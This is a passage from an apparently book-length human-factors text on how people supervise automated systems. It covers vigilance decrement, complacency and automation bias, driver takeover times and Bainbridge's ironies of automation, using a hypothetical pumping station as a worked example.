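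Expertise could explain some of the rest. The nuclear operators' ratings suggest that they noticed they were losing track of the process. People who notice this can check more often or slow down, and may then maintain their performance with extra effort. A student with an hour's practice may not recognise the warning signs. These adjustments would also require spare time, which nuclear crews often have but the students facing a screen of moving boxes lacked.

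The crews also worked in threes and followed written procedures. A colleague can catch what one operator misses, and a procedure still directs people to particular valves and readings when a computer carries out the steps. Most laboratory participants had neither colleagues nor procedures. Because these safeguards depend on how the work is organised, they could protect a well-staffed control room but not a lone supervisor. The pumping station's lone night-shift operator is in some ways closer to the students than to the crews.

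Surprise is harder to assess because every scenario in the 2020 paper contained a valve fault, so crews had good reason to expect one by the second or third scenario. Many laboratory experiments have the same weakness because their participants also face several failures in one session.

Task complexity, which Jamieson and Skraaning emphasise most, is the least tested explanation. Their participants also differed from the students in expertise, team size, procedures and equipment. To isolate complexity, an experiment would have to give the same professionals simple and complex versions of one task, with the same automation failing in both.

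On present evidence, more automation probably makes failures harder to handle for a person who works alone, has little time and has no part in choosing the actions. It is not yet known whether the same is true for experienced crews with procedures and time.

### Do level scales help designers?

Kaber himself reopened the question of what the scales are for in a 2018 paper, which a journal published with replies from other specialists. According to the trade publication EE World, he argued that designers should avoid some levels altogether, that levels do not settle who is responsible for the outcome, and that they may not address the right design question. He nevertheless wanted to keep the approach and make it more detailed. Jamieson and Skraaning recount that he defended level scales as handy and as the best that researchers had to offer designers.

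Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a convenient model is not useful if it predicts poorly. A more detailed model would also require far more data on human performance, which researchers had lacked for decades and were unlikely to get. They suspected that the concept itself was flawed.

Critics' best evidence against the scales came from people who had tried to use them. A working group reporting to the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which cannot all be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker who had reviewed scales including Endsley and Kaber's asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

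Jamieson and Skraaning had met the same difficulty with a simulator experiment from 1998. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from the simulator's records. They counted how often and for how long controllers, safety protections and automatic programs acted, and subtracted what the operators did by hand. Different formulas gave different answers, none matched the experts' judgement, and almost any classification was possible.

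Other replies were less hostile to the scales but still doubted how useful they could be. Sheridan, who had co-written the first ten-level scale, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected large systems to depend mostly on experience and trial and error. John Lee thought designers of automated vehicles would do better to consider several perspectives than to refine the single question of "who does what".

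The level of automation gives a quick but incomplete answer to this question. At the pumping station, "level 9" does not specify how many people are watching, how long they have to respond, or whether a second meter would reveal a stuck sensor. Designers need those details, and then a trial with the people who will do the job, to know how a failure will turn out.

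## How well can people watch for rare failures?

In most of the experiments described so far, either a message announced the failure or failures came so often that participants expected the next one. A level 9 supervisor usually has neither kind of help. The operator at the pumping station has to notice the stuck sensor herself, perhaps after it has worked for years.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

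Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, treats monitoring as a series of decisions based on uncertain evidence. At each event a fault is either present or absent, and the supervisor either intervenes or does nothing. Intervening on a real fault is a hit, and doing nothing about it is a miss. Intervening when nothing is wrong is a false alarm.

All three rates depend on the supervisor's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell faulty events from normal ones, and on their decision threshold, meaning how strong the evidence must be before they act. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. A hit rate therefore means little by itself, since someone who intervened at every event would never miss a fault.

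Suppose one event in 10,000 is a fault, and a supervisor catches 90 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal events. A million events contain 100 faults and 999,900 normal events. The supervisor catches 90 of the faults and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 90 of the 10,089 interventions, or 0.9 per cent, are warranted. If an event is one minute's readings at the pumping station, 10,000 events last about a week. The operators would interfere with healthy pumps about 100 times a week and catch less than one real fault a week on average.

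A sensible supervisor would soon demand stronger evidence before reporting a fault. The usual version of signal detection theory assumes that the evidence from normal and faulty events follows two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, a supervisor with the same sensitivity who cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent will catch only about 46 per cent of faults.

| Per million events | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
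|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 90 | 46 |
| Faults missed | 10 | 54 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of interventions that are warranted | 0.9% | 31% |

The higher threshold avoids 9,899 false alarms at the price of 44 more missed faults. It is the better choice unless a miss costs more than about 225 times as much as a false alarm. More generally, the supervisor should intervene when the evidence is more probable under a fault than under normal running by a factor of at least:

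(odds against a fault) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If the odds against a fault are 9,999 to 1 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a supervisor should intervene only when the evidence is at least about 10 times as probable under a fault as under normal operation. If engineers make faults ten times rarer, that factor rises to about 100. Even a perfectly rational supervisor will therefore intervene less readily when the system is more reliable, and she will miss a larger share of the faults that remain.

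### Mackworth's clock

The calculation assumes that a supervisor's sensitivity and threshold stay the same all day. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied why wartime radar operators missed faint echoes, showed in 1948 that performance changes within an hour. Each participant spent two hours alone watching a pointer that jumped round a blank dial once a second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they noticed.

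Mackworth's subjects detected about 85 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about three-quarters after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks, including industrial process control, semi-automated train driving and the detection of computer intrusions. The double jumps were rare by laboratory standards, at one in 150, but far more frequent than the one fault in 10,000 in the example above.

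One explanation is that a person who must keep discriminating between similar events uses up mental resources faster than they recover, and so becomes less sensitive to signals. Participants in vigilance experiments do tend to rate the work as demanding, although they hardly move. A rival explanation is that watching is dull, so people's minds wander and they miss signals they could easily have seen. People may also see as well as before but become less willing to respond. They may begin the watch expecting frequent signals, find that there are few, and raise their threshold for responding.

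False alarms help separate these explanations. If people only raise their threshold, hits and false alarms fall together and sensitivity stays the same. If they lose sensitivity, hits fall without that drop in false alarms. Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity fell when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In other tasks, most of the decline in hits came from a higher threshold. The pumping station's readings change slowly and stay on the screen, so its operator may still see and judge them well while becoming less ready to act.

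To identify mind-wandering, researchers have to vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people respond at each strength, since hits and false alarms alone cannot reveal it. A higher threshold for responding moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Mind-wandering lowers its ceiling, because an absent-minded person misses even the most obvious signals. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared curves from the start and end of a watch by 99 young adults and found all three changes. The three causes can therefore act together, though the mixture probably differs from one job to another.

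Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. Few designers would now count on perfection, but they need to know how many faults a supervisor will miss. The decline of about ten percentage points on Mackworth's clock test is a poor guide to that, because his participants had nothing else to do and no computer to rely on.

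### A computer that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) added both in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which reports two experiments with 40 people. The first appears to be one that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. In it, 24 adults used a simple flight simulation, keeping a target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges for them.

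The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. If the computer missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

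The computer's reliability was constant for one group of participants and variable for the other. In the constant group, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for half the participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half. In the variable group, it alternated between these two rates. The average reliability over the session was the same for both groups.

After about 20 minutes, the group whose computer varied in reliability was catching far more of the computer's failures than the group whose computer had constant reliability. The variable group's detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The rates usually quoted for the whole experiment are 82 per cent for the variable group and 33 per cent for the constant group. The computer missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block, so at those rates people in the variable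 group found nearly four of them and people in the constant group found one or two.

The constant group could do the task, since both groups had been about equally good at it when they watched the gauges by hand in training. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the gauge computer off, and the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the other group. The weakness appeared when other work competed for people's attention. In the second experiment they had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

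Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the difference to how people form opinions of machines. If a machine behaves the same way every time, people form an opinion of it early and have no reason to revise it. If its performance keeps changing, they cannot settle on an opinion in this way. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what participants thought of the computer.

The failures were also frequent, occurring two to seven times every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the same problem would limit systems that are at least 99 per cent reliable, the kind most real supervisors work with, but they did not test any. Their participants had only two hours to get used to the computer.

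### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers call the constant group's behaviour complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. A complacent operator at the pumping station seldom looks at the inflow meter, while one with automation bias may look at it, see that it disagrees with the computer, and decide the meter is wrong. She may also take the lack of an alarm as proof that the station is safe.

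Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to each. Even automation bias, which looks like an error of judgement, depends on where people direct their attention.

The way an aid fails affects how well people perform afterward. In a simulated process control task, people first worked with a diagnostic aid that was always right. The aid then disappeared without warning for some of them and gave a wrong diagnosis to others. Those who lost the aid became slower and somewhat less accurate. People who received a wrong diagnosis, which is similar to a reading from a stuck level sensor, lost much more accuracy.

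Professionals can also look at a display without taking it in. For *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced airline pilots during a simulated flight. The pilots watched speed, altitude and other basic readings much more than the indicators of what the automation was set to do. They often did not notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the indicator but did not work out what the new mode would make the aircraft do.

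### The first failure

People are most likely to miss the first failure after a long period of success. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave each participant just one automation failure in a 30-minute session. When participants also had the joystick and fuel tasks, they were worse at spotting this failure than at spotting malfunctions on gauges they monitored manually. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

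Expectation explains part of this. Suppose a supervisor starts with no idea how often a system fails and revises her estimate after each run. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this kind of learning, estimates the chance of failure on the next run as (failures so far + 1) ÷ (runs so far + 2). After 8 faultless runs the estimate is 10 per cent, and after 998 it is 0.1 per cent. By the reasoning in the signal detection example, her threshold should rise as the estimate falls, so it should be highest just before the first failure. That failure roughly doubles the estimate, so she has reason to be more alert for the next.

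The operator also has disadvantages that the formula leaves out. She has never seen this system fail, so she may not know what a failure looks like on the display, and every odd reading so far has had an innocent explanation. She may have stopped checking the meter altogether, in which case she won't see the evidence of a failure, however strong it is.

Experiments tend to understate how often supervisors miss a first failure, because each participant can experience only one. After that, the participant knows that the system can fail. To estimate the rate, an experimenter needs many participants, each of whom works with a faultless system for a long time before it fails once. Such experiments are expensive, and even a long one lasts days, while real supervisors may wait years for a failure.

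### Can a good supervisor miss a fault?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a fault does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To prove complacency, a researcher must show that the person looked less often than they should have.

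In the flight simulation, each malfunction lasted ten seconds before it disappeared. A participant who looked at the gauges every 12 seconds and recognised every fault they saw would catch about 83 per cent of malfunctions, while one who looked every 30 seconds would catch 33 per cent. These figures are close to the detection rates of the variable and constant groups, respectively. Detection rates alone are not enough to judge which interval was right, because every look at the gauges took attention away from the joystick and the fuel.

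At the pumping station, the best policy may even be never to check the inflow meter. Suppose that each check costs 50 cents in time taken from other work, that a flood costs €200,000, and that the operator can prevent it if she notices a stuck sensor within 15 minutes. Checking every 15 minutes costs €2 an hour and catches every such fault. If the sensor sticks once in 1,000 hours, floods would cost an average of €200 an hour without the checks, so checking is well worthwhile. If it sticks less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, the checks cost more than the floods they prevent. Checking half as often would halve both the cost and the benefit, so it would still lose money. An operator who stopped checking for this reason would miss every fault but would not be complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

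The economics paper *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models people who can process only limited information and must decide which situations to plan for. The model predicts that they will be unprepared for a situation if it is improbable and the best action in it has little to do with the best action in normal times. Both conditions apply to a level 9 supervisor, who usually does best to leave the system alone but in a rare failure must suddenly do something quite different.

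However, the optimal strategy for the supervisor may not be optimal for everyone else. The €200,000 might cover the station's own pumps but not the flooded homes nearby. An operator who counts only her employer's losses would then stop checking too early. Applying Moray and Inagaki's standard therefore requires deciding whose losses count before working out how often a supervisor should check.

Some evidence suggests that the constant group in the flight simulation looked too seldom. The variable group caught many more failures, yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how well they tracked the target or managed the fuel. This suggests that the constant group could also have caught more failures without doing measurably worse at its other tasks. Optimal sampling would also have led people to look more often when the computer missed seven malfunctions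 per block than when it missed two, but detection did not differ significantly between these two halves of the constant group. With 24 people split four ways, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest difference in either comparison.

### What an experiment has to measure

To tell whether people check an automated system often enough, a researcher has to record each time they look at a reading, either with an eye tracker or by hiding each reading behind a button and logging the presses. The researcher also has to know how often faults occur and how often participants believe they occur, because someone who underestimates the risk and so checks too rarely has a different problem from someone who knows the risk and ignores it.

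The experiment must also set what participants lose by missing a fault and what they lose by looking away from their other tasks, and participants need to know both. If they are only told to "supervise the automation" while concentrating on something else, they don't know how to weigh one loss against the other. A method for studying attention and risk in the catalogue of SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, includes most of these elements. It measures how often an operator samples in relation to the losses from sampling, the losses from losing control and the operator's willingness to take risks, and it compares the results with two models of ideal behaviour.

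With these measurements, a researcher can calculate the best sampling rate and compare it with the actual one. Someone who looks less often than the best rate is complacent, even if they miss nothing, while someone who looks often enough but misses faults that occur between looks is unlucky. If someone looks straight at a fault and does not react, the problem is in recognising it or in the threshold for acting, and looking more often would not help much.

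In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Each fault had a known set of readings that a person needed to check to verify the diagnosis, so complacency could be measured by comparing what participants checked with that set. Participants generally checked too few readings. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, but some who had checked too little still avoided the error. Complacency was therefore real in this task, but missed errors alone would have been an unreliable measure of it.

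### Where drivers look

The largest body of evidence on where supervisors look comes from studies of driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Every study compared manual driving with SAE level 2, which requires the driver to keep watching the road.

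| Outcome with level 2 engaged | Standardised change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts away from driving | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| More time on other tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| More time on other tasks, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| More time on other tasks, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Lower mental workload | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |

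A standardised change is a difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The shift in gaze is the best-supported result. Vasta and Biondi still found it when they looked separately at glances towards the instrument panel, elsewhere off the road and at the road itself, and they found no sign of publication bias, in which journals publish only the favourable studies. The result for other tasks is weaker. It came mostly from three simulator samples, it was not significant on real roads, and there were signs of publication bias.

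Drivers looked away more even though their workload was about the same. An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), had found a large drop in self-rated workload, from an average of 43.5 per cent in manual driving to 22.7 per cent when the car both steered and controlled its speed. The review included cars that do not require the driver to keep watching and used only drivers' own ratings, which may explain much of the difference between the two findings. If so, having to supervise the automation offsets some of the reduction in workload.

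The earlier review also shows that drivers' awareness depends on how they use the attention that automation frees. Drivers of highly automated cars could be more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if the experimenter asked them to look out for objects or gave them a reason to, but they became less aware if they took up something else. Drivers left to themselves were likely to do so. In 12 studies of tasks on an in-car display, they completed 261 per cent as many tasks as in manual driving.

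Familiarity may make this worse. In one of the road studies that Vasta and Biondi pooled, drivers as a group did no more secondary tasks with level 2 engaged, but those who already had experience with such systems did. Another of the studies followed ten drivers for four weeks. They handled their phones more with the system on, but only later in the period. Growing trust in the car would produce this pattern, although the studies were small.

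Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too. A shift in gaze of half a standard deviation does not show that drivers looked at the road too little, because none of these averages compares how often they looked with how often the traffic required them to look. The US road safety agency's guidelines on in-car displays treat single glances away from the road of more than two seconds as a danger sign, and a driver could look away more often without looking away for that long. But a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 56 metres in two seconds, so the margin for checking too rarely is much smaller than at the pumping station.

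### Watching cars and drones

Some supervisors watch a vehicle from outside it. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 students and researchers at Cranfield University monitor a simulated driverless car and drone. Participants used camera screens, a vest that vibrated on the side a hazard was approaching from, or both. Each person did three trials with each of the six combinations of vehicle and equipment. After about ten seconds, a sound announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in. Participants reported how many there were and where they came from, then rated their own awareness and workload.

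Participants felt less aware when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car, and found it harder work. The type of vehicle accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in awareness and 60 per cent of the variation in workload, after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared of .291 and .598). Hazards could reach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, but the car from only eight positions on the ground. The vest's signals were also more complicated for the drone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scene's difficulty from that of the display's.

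People rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, by 0.77 standard deviations when they had only the vest and 0.80 when they had both. Workload barely changed. The vest-only result calls for caution because participants felt more aware with the screens off than with four camera views, and the published analysis used these ratings rather than the accuracy of their hazard reports.

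The experiment also left out the hardest part of a supervisor's job, which is noticing a rare failure without being alerted to it. Every trial included a hazard, a sound marked its arrival, and participants had unlimited time to answer. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for longer sessions and slower work.

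## Why is it hard to take over after noticing a problem?

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it in time. Each step takes longer if the supervisor has lost track of the system or lacks practice.

### Five stages and a deadline

An intervention has five stages. The supervisor detects that something is wrong, understands what it is, chooses a response, acts, and stabilises the system, which means bringing it to a state that no longer needs emergency correction. The time budget runs from the first sign of the problem to the last moment at which a completed intervention can still prevent harm. The supervisor succeeds only if:

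detecting + understanding + choosing + acting + stabilising < time budget

Suppose a car at SAE level 2 is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) and does not react to a lorry standing in its lane. The driver can first see the lorry from 150 metres away, so she has five seconds to steer into the next lane. At the pumping station, the operator has 20 minutes to deal with the stuck sensor. The stage times below are invented for illustration.

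| Stage | Driver watching the road | Driver who has just glanced away for 2 seconds | Pumping station operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 15 min |
| Understand | 1 s | 1 s | 1 min |
| Choose | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 1 min |
| Act | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 min |
| Stabilise | 2 s | 2 s | 2 min |
| **Total** | **4.5 s** | **6.5 s** | **19.5 min** |
| **Time budget** | **5 s** | **5 s** | **20 min** |

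The attentive driver gets past the lorry with half a second to spare. If she glances away for two seconds at the wrong moment, she is 1.5 seconds too late, or 45 metres at that speed. The pumping station operator, by contrast, can overlook the fault for a quarter of an hour and still prevent the flood.

Suppose a van blocks the driver's view until the lorry is 100 metres away. The time budget falls to 3.3 seconds, but the last four stages alone take four seconds, so she would hit the lorry even if she noticed it instantly. The car still formally has a human monitor, but she can't prevent the crash. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes meaningful human control as including the capacity to make informed choices within an adequate time, which she doesn't have here.

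In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote that people can shut down an industrial process by hand if it can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process.

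For failures of intermediate speed, operators may be able to gain time with a response they have practised until they can do it without thinking. A driver who brakes at the first sign of trouble, before she understands it, has longer to work out what is wrong. Diagnosis and response can therefore overlap, but only if the practised response suits the fault.

### How quickly do drivers take over?

Most measurements of takeovers come from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, to when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest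 average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
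| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers who have more time to take over take longer, partly because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat before doing so. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, as reported in the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). A slow takeover may therefore be due more to low urgency than to inability to respond faster.

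A level 9 supervisor would probably take longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and people were about a second faster the second time. The averages also left out anyone who never responded. Only 62 of the 520 conditions involved SAE level 2, the closest match to level 9, and only 34 had no takeover request. In the rest, a request told drivers when to act, so they didn't have to do most of the work of detecting the problem.

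An average also hides the slow responses that cause accidents. Suppose drivers' response times average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 100 would then take more than seven seconds, and one in 1,000 would take more than about ten. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish how large a time budget is safe.

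Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis later pooled 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*. Like the 2019 analysis, they found that drivers took over faster when they received a request and more slowly when they had a larger time budget. But they also found that drivers took over faster in heavier traffic and more slowly after urgent requests, whereas the 2019 analysis found the opposite for traffic and urgent situations. Traffic could plausibly have either effect, since it keeps drivers alert but gives them more to check before they act.

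### Hands on the wheel

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions of the start of manual driving. Some researchers say it starts when the driver is physically ready, for example with her hands back on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually steering by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal through more than 10 per cent of its travel. Drivers take about as long to put their hands on the wheel in an easy situation as in a difficult one, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel is therefore a poor measure of whether the driver has understood the situation.

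Regaining control takes longer than making the first deliberate input. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) had drivers in a simulator resume control from a highly automated car. The automation switched off at regular intervals in one condition and, in the other, when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers at 70 miles an hour needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, according to the *Literature Review of Handover Issues* by Venturer, a British driverless car project. The car travels more than a kilometre in that time. A driver may still avoid an obstacle before her steering settles, but with less precise control.

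Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Some of this association probably arises because emergencies cause both quick reactions and crashes. Even so, a manufacturer that tried only to minimise takeover time could encourage drivers to swerve before looking.

Drivers therefore need time after the first input as well as before it. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets recommended in earlier experiments with how long drivers took to respond. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers about 260 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds. To give this much warning, the car would have to detect 260 metres before a hazard that it could not cope. A car that has failed to recognise a stationary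 lorry can't give that warning, so the driver has only the time left after she notices the mistake herself.

### Reconstructing what is happening

An operator who has not been in control takes longer to understand what is happening. An operator who runs a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of it that includes predictions and earlier decisions as well as current readings. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. The pumping station's total time budget is 20 minutes, so an operator who has lost situation awareness may have to choose a response before she has time to rebuild it.

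The operator also has to know what the automation is doing. Mode confusion occurs when a supervisor believes the automation is following one set of rules while it is following another. Suppose the pumping station has an energy-saving mode that lets the sump fill to 2.5 metres before another pump starts. An operator who reads the water level correctly can still misinterpret it. If she does not realise this mode is on, she may treat normal filling as a fault. If she wrongly believes it is on, she may wait while a real fault develops.

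An operator's wrong belief about the automation can also make her intervention fail, because a pump she starts by hand may stop again when the computer applies a rule she has forgotten. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) includes what the automation is doing and why it did that among the questions operators ask. The eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens showed that even experienced airline pilots can lose track of what the automation is doing and why.

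Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a pump at the station is wearing out and moves less water each week at a given speed. The computer gradually runs it faster to keep the water level at 2.0 metres. The level starts to rise only when the pump is at full speed and can no longer keep up. An operator who set the speed by hand would have noticed that she had to keep turning it up. At level 9, she may see a steady water level for weeks and then have only minutes to deal with the failure.

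When a machine keeps working as its parts deteriorate, a quality engineers often admire, the deterioration is harder to see. Bainbridge called this camouflage and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A display of pump speed beside the water level would reveal the deterioration if the operator knew what speed to expect.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* reports no experiment, but it explains how these difficulties reinforce one another. It starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The designer's own mistakes can then become a major source of trouble in the plant. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to specialists who treat human variability as a liability,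 although few of their own training programmes and procedures would work without that variability.

Automation handles ordinary running, so the operator gets little practice controlling the plant. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct herself. She then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own last correction.

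The operator's knowledge also fades. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. In 1983 many supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack this experience.

Taking over demands more of the operator than ordinary control does because something is usually wrong with the process. She has to take unusual actions, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But she has less skill than she used to, and correcting her own mistakes adds to her workload.

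The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet expects her to check its work, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If engineers can write down the rules for a decision, the computer can apply them faster and consider more factors than she can, so she can't verify each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should prevail when she disagrees with the computer.

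That conclusion is too strong for some systems. The pumping station operator can notice that more water is arriving than leaving without being better than the computer at choosing pumps. Checking a result can be much easier than producing it, especially with an independent source of information such as the inflow meter. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where a bad decision looks like a good one until it is too late to reverse.

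Bainbridge recognised that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so they may require the greatest investment in operator training.

### Which skills do pilots lose?

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this reasoning on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew with different amounts of automation, and a copilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks but gave no advice.

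The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, although only two of them practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots how to steer. They had the most trouble controlling speed after abandoning a landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

Navigation was much worse. Every pilot had trained to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment correctly, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Their difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

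The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the system that warns pilots of such failures.

| Pilots out of 16 who... | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was wrong | All airspeed readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left their altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

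Almost all the pilots detected each failure, but many still got into trouble. All five who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust, and half the group triggered at least four warnings. Nearly all of them eventually found the cause, but only after the aircraft had come close to a stall. Judging these pilots by detection alone would have overstated how well they could intervene.

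The results support Bainbridge's claims about knowledge and diagnosis more than those about manual control. They also fit a 1971 study in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to follow procedures and keep track of the flight. Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that well-learned hand-eye skills are like riding a bike. Manual skill still benefits from use. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) found a significant effect of practice and training among 57 Airbus pilots.

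Casner and colleagues did not test their pilots' skills before the pilots began flying automated aircraft, so nobody can say how much skill each one had lost. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56) and triggered more stall warnings (r = .76). Following the automation closely may preserve these skills, or less skilled pilots may be more prone to distraction. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

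### The automation conundrum

Bainbridge described the position of a supervisor whose system rarely needs help. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley argues that such a supervisor becomes less prepared to take over as the system improves, a problem she calls the automation conundrum. She attributes it to misplaced trust and to the supervisor's shift from active to passive processing.

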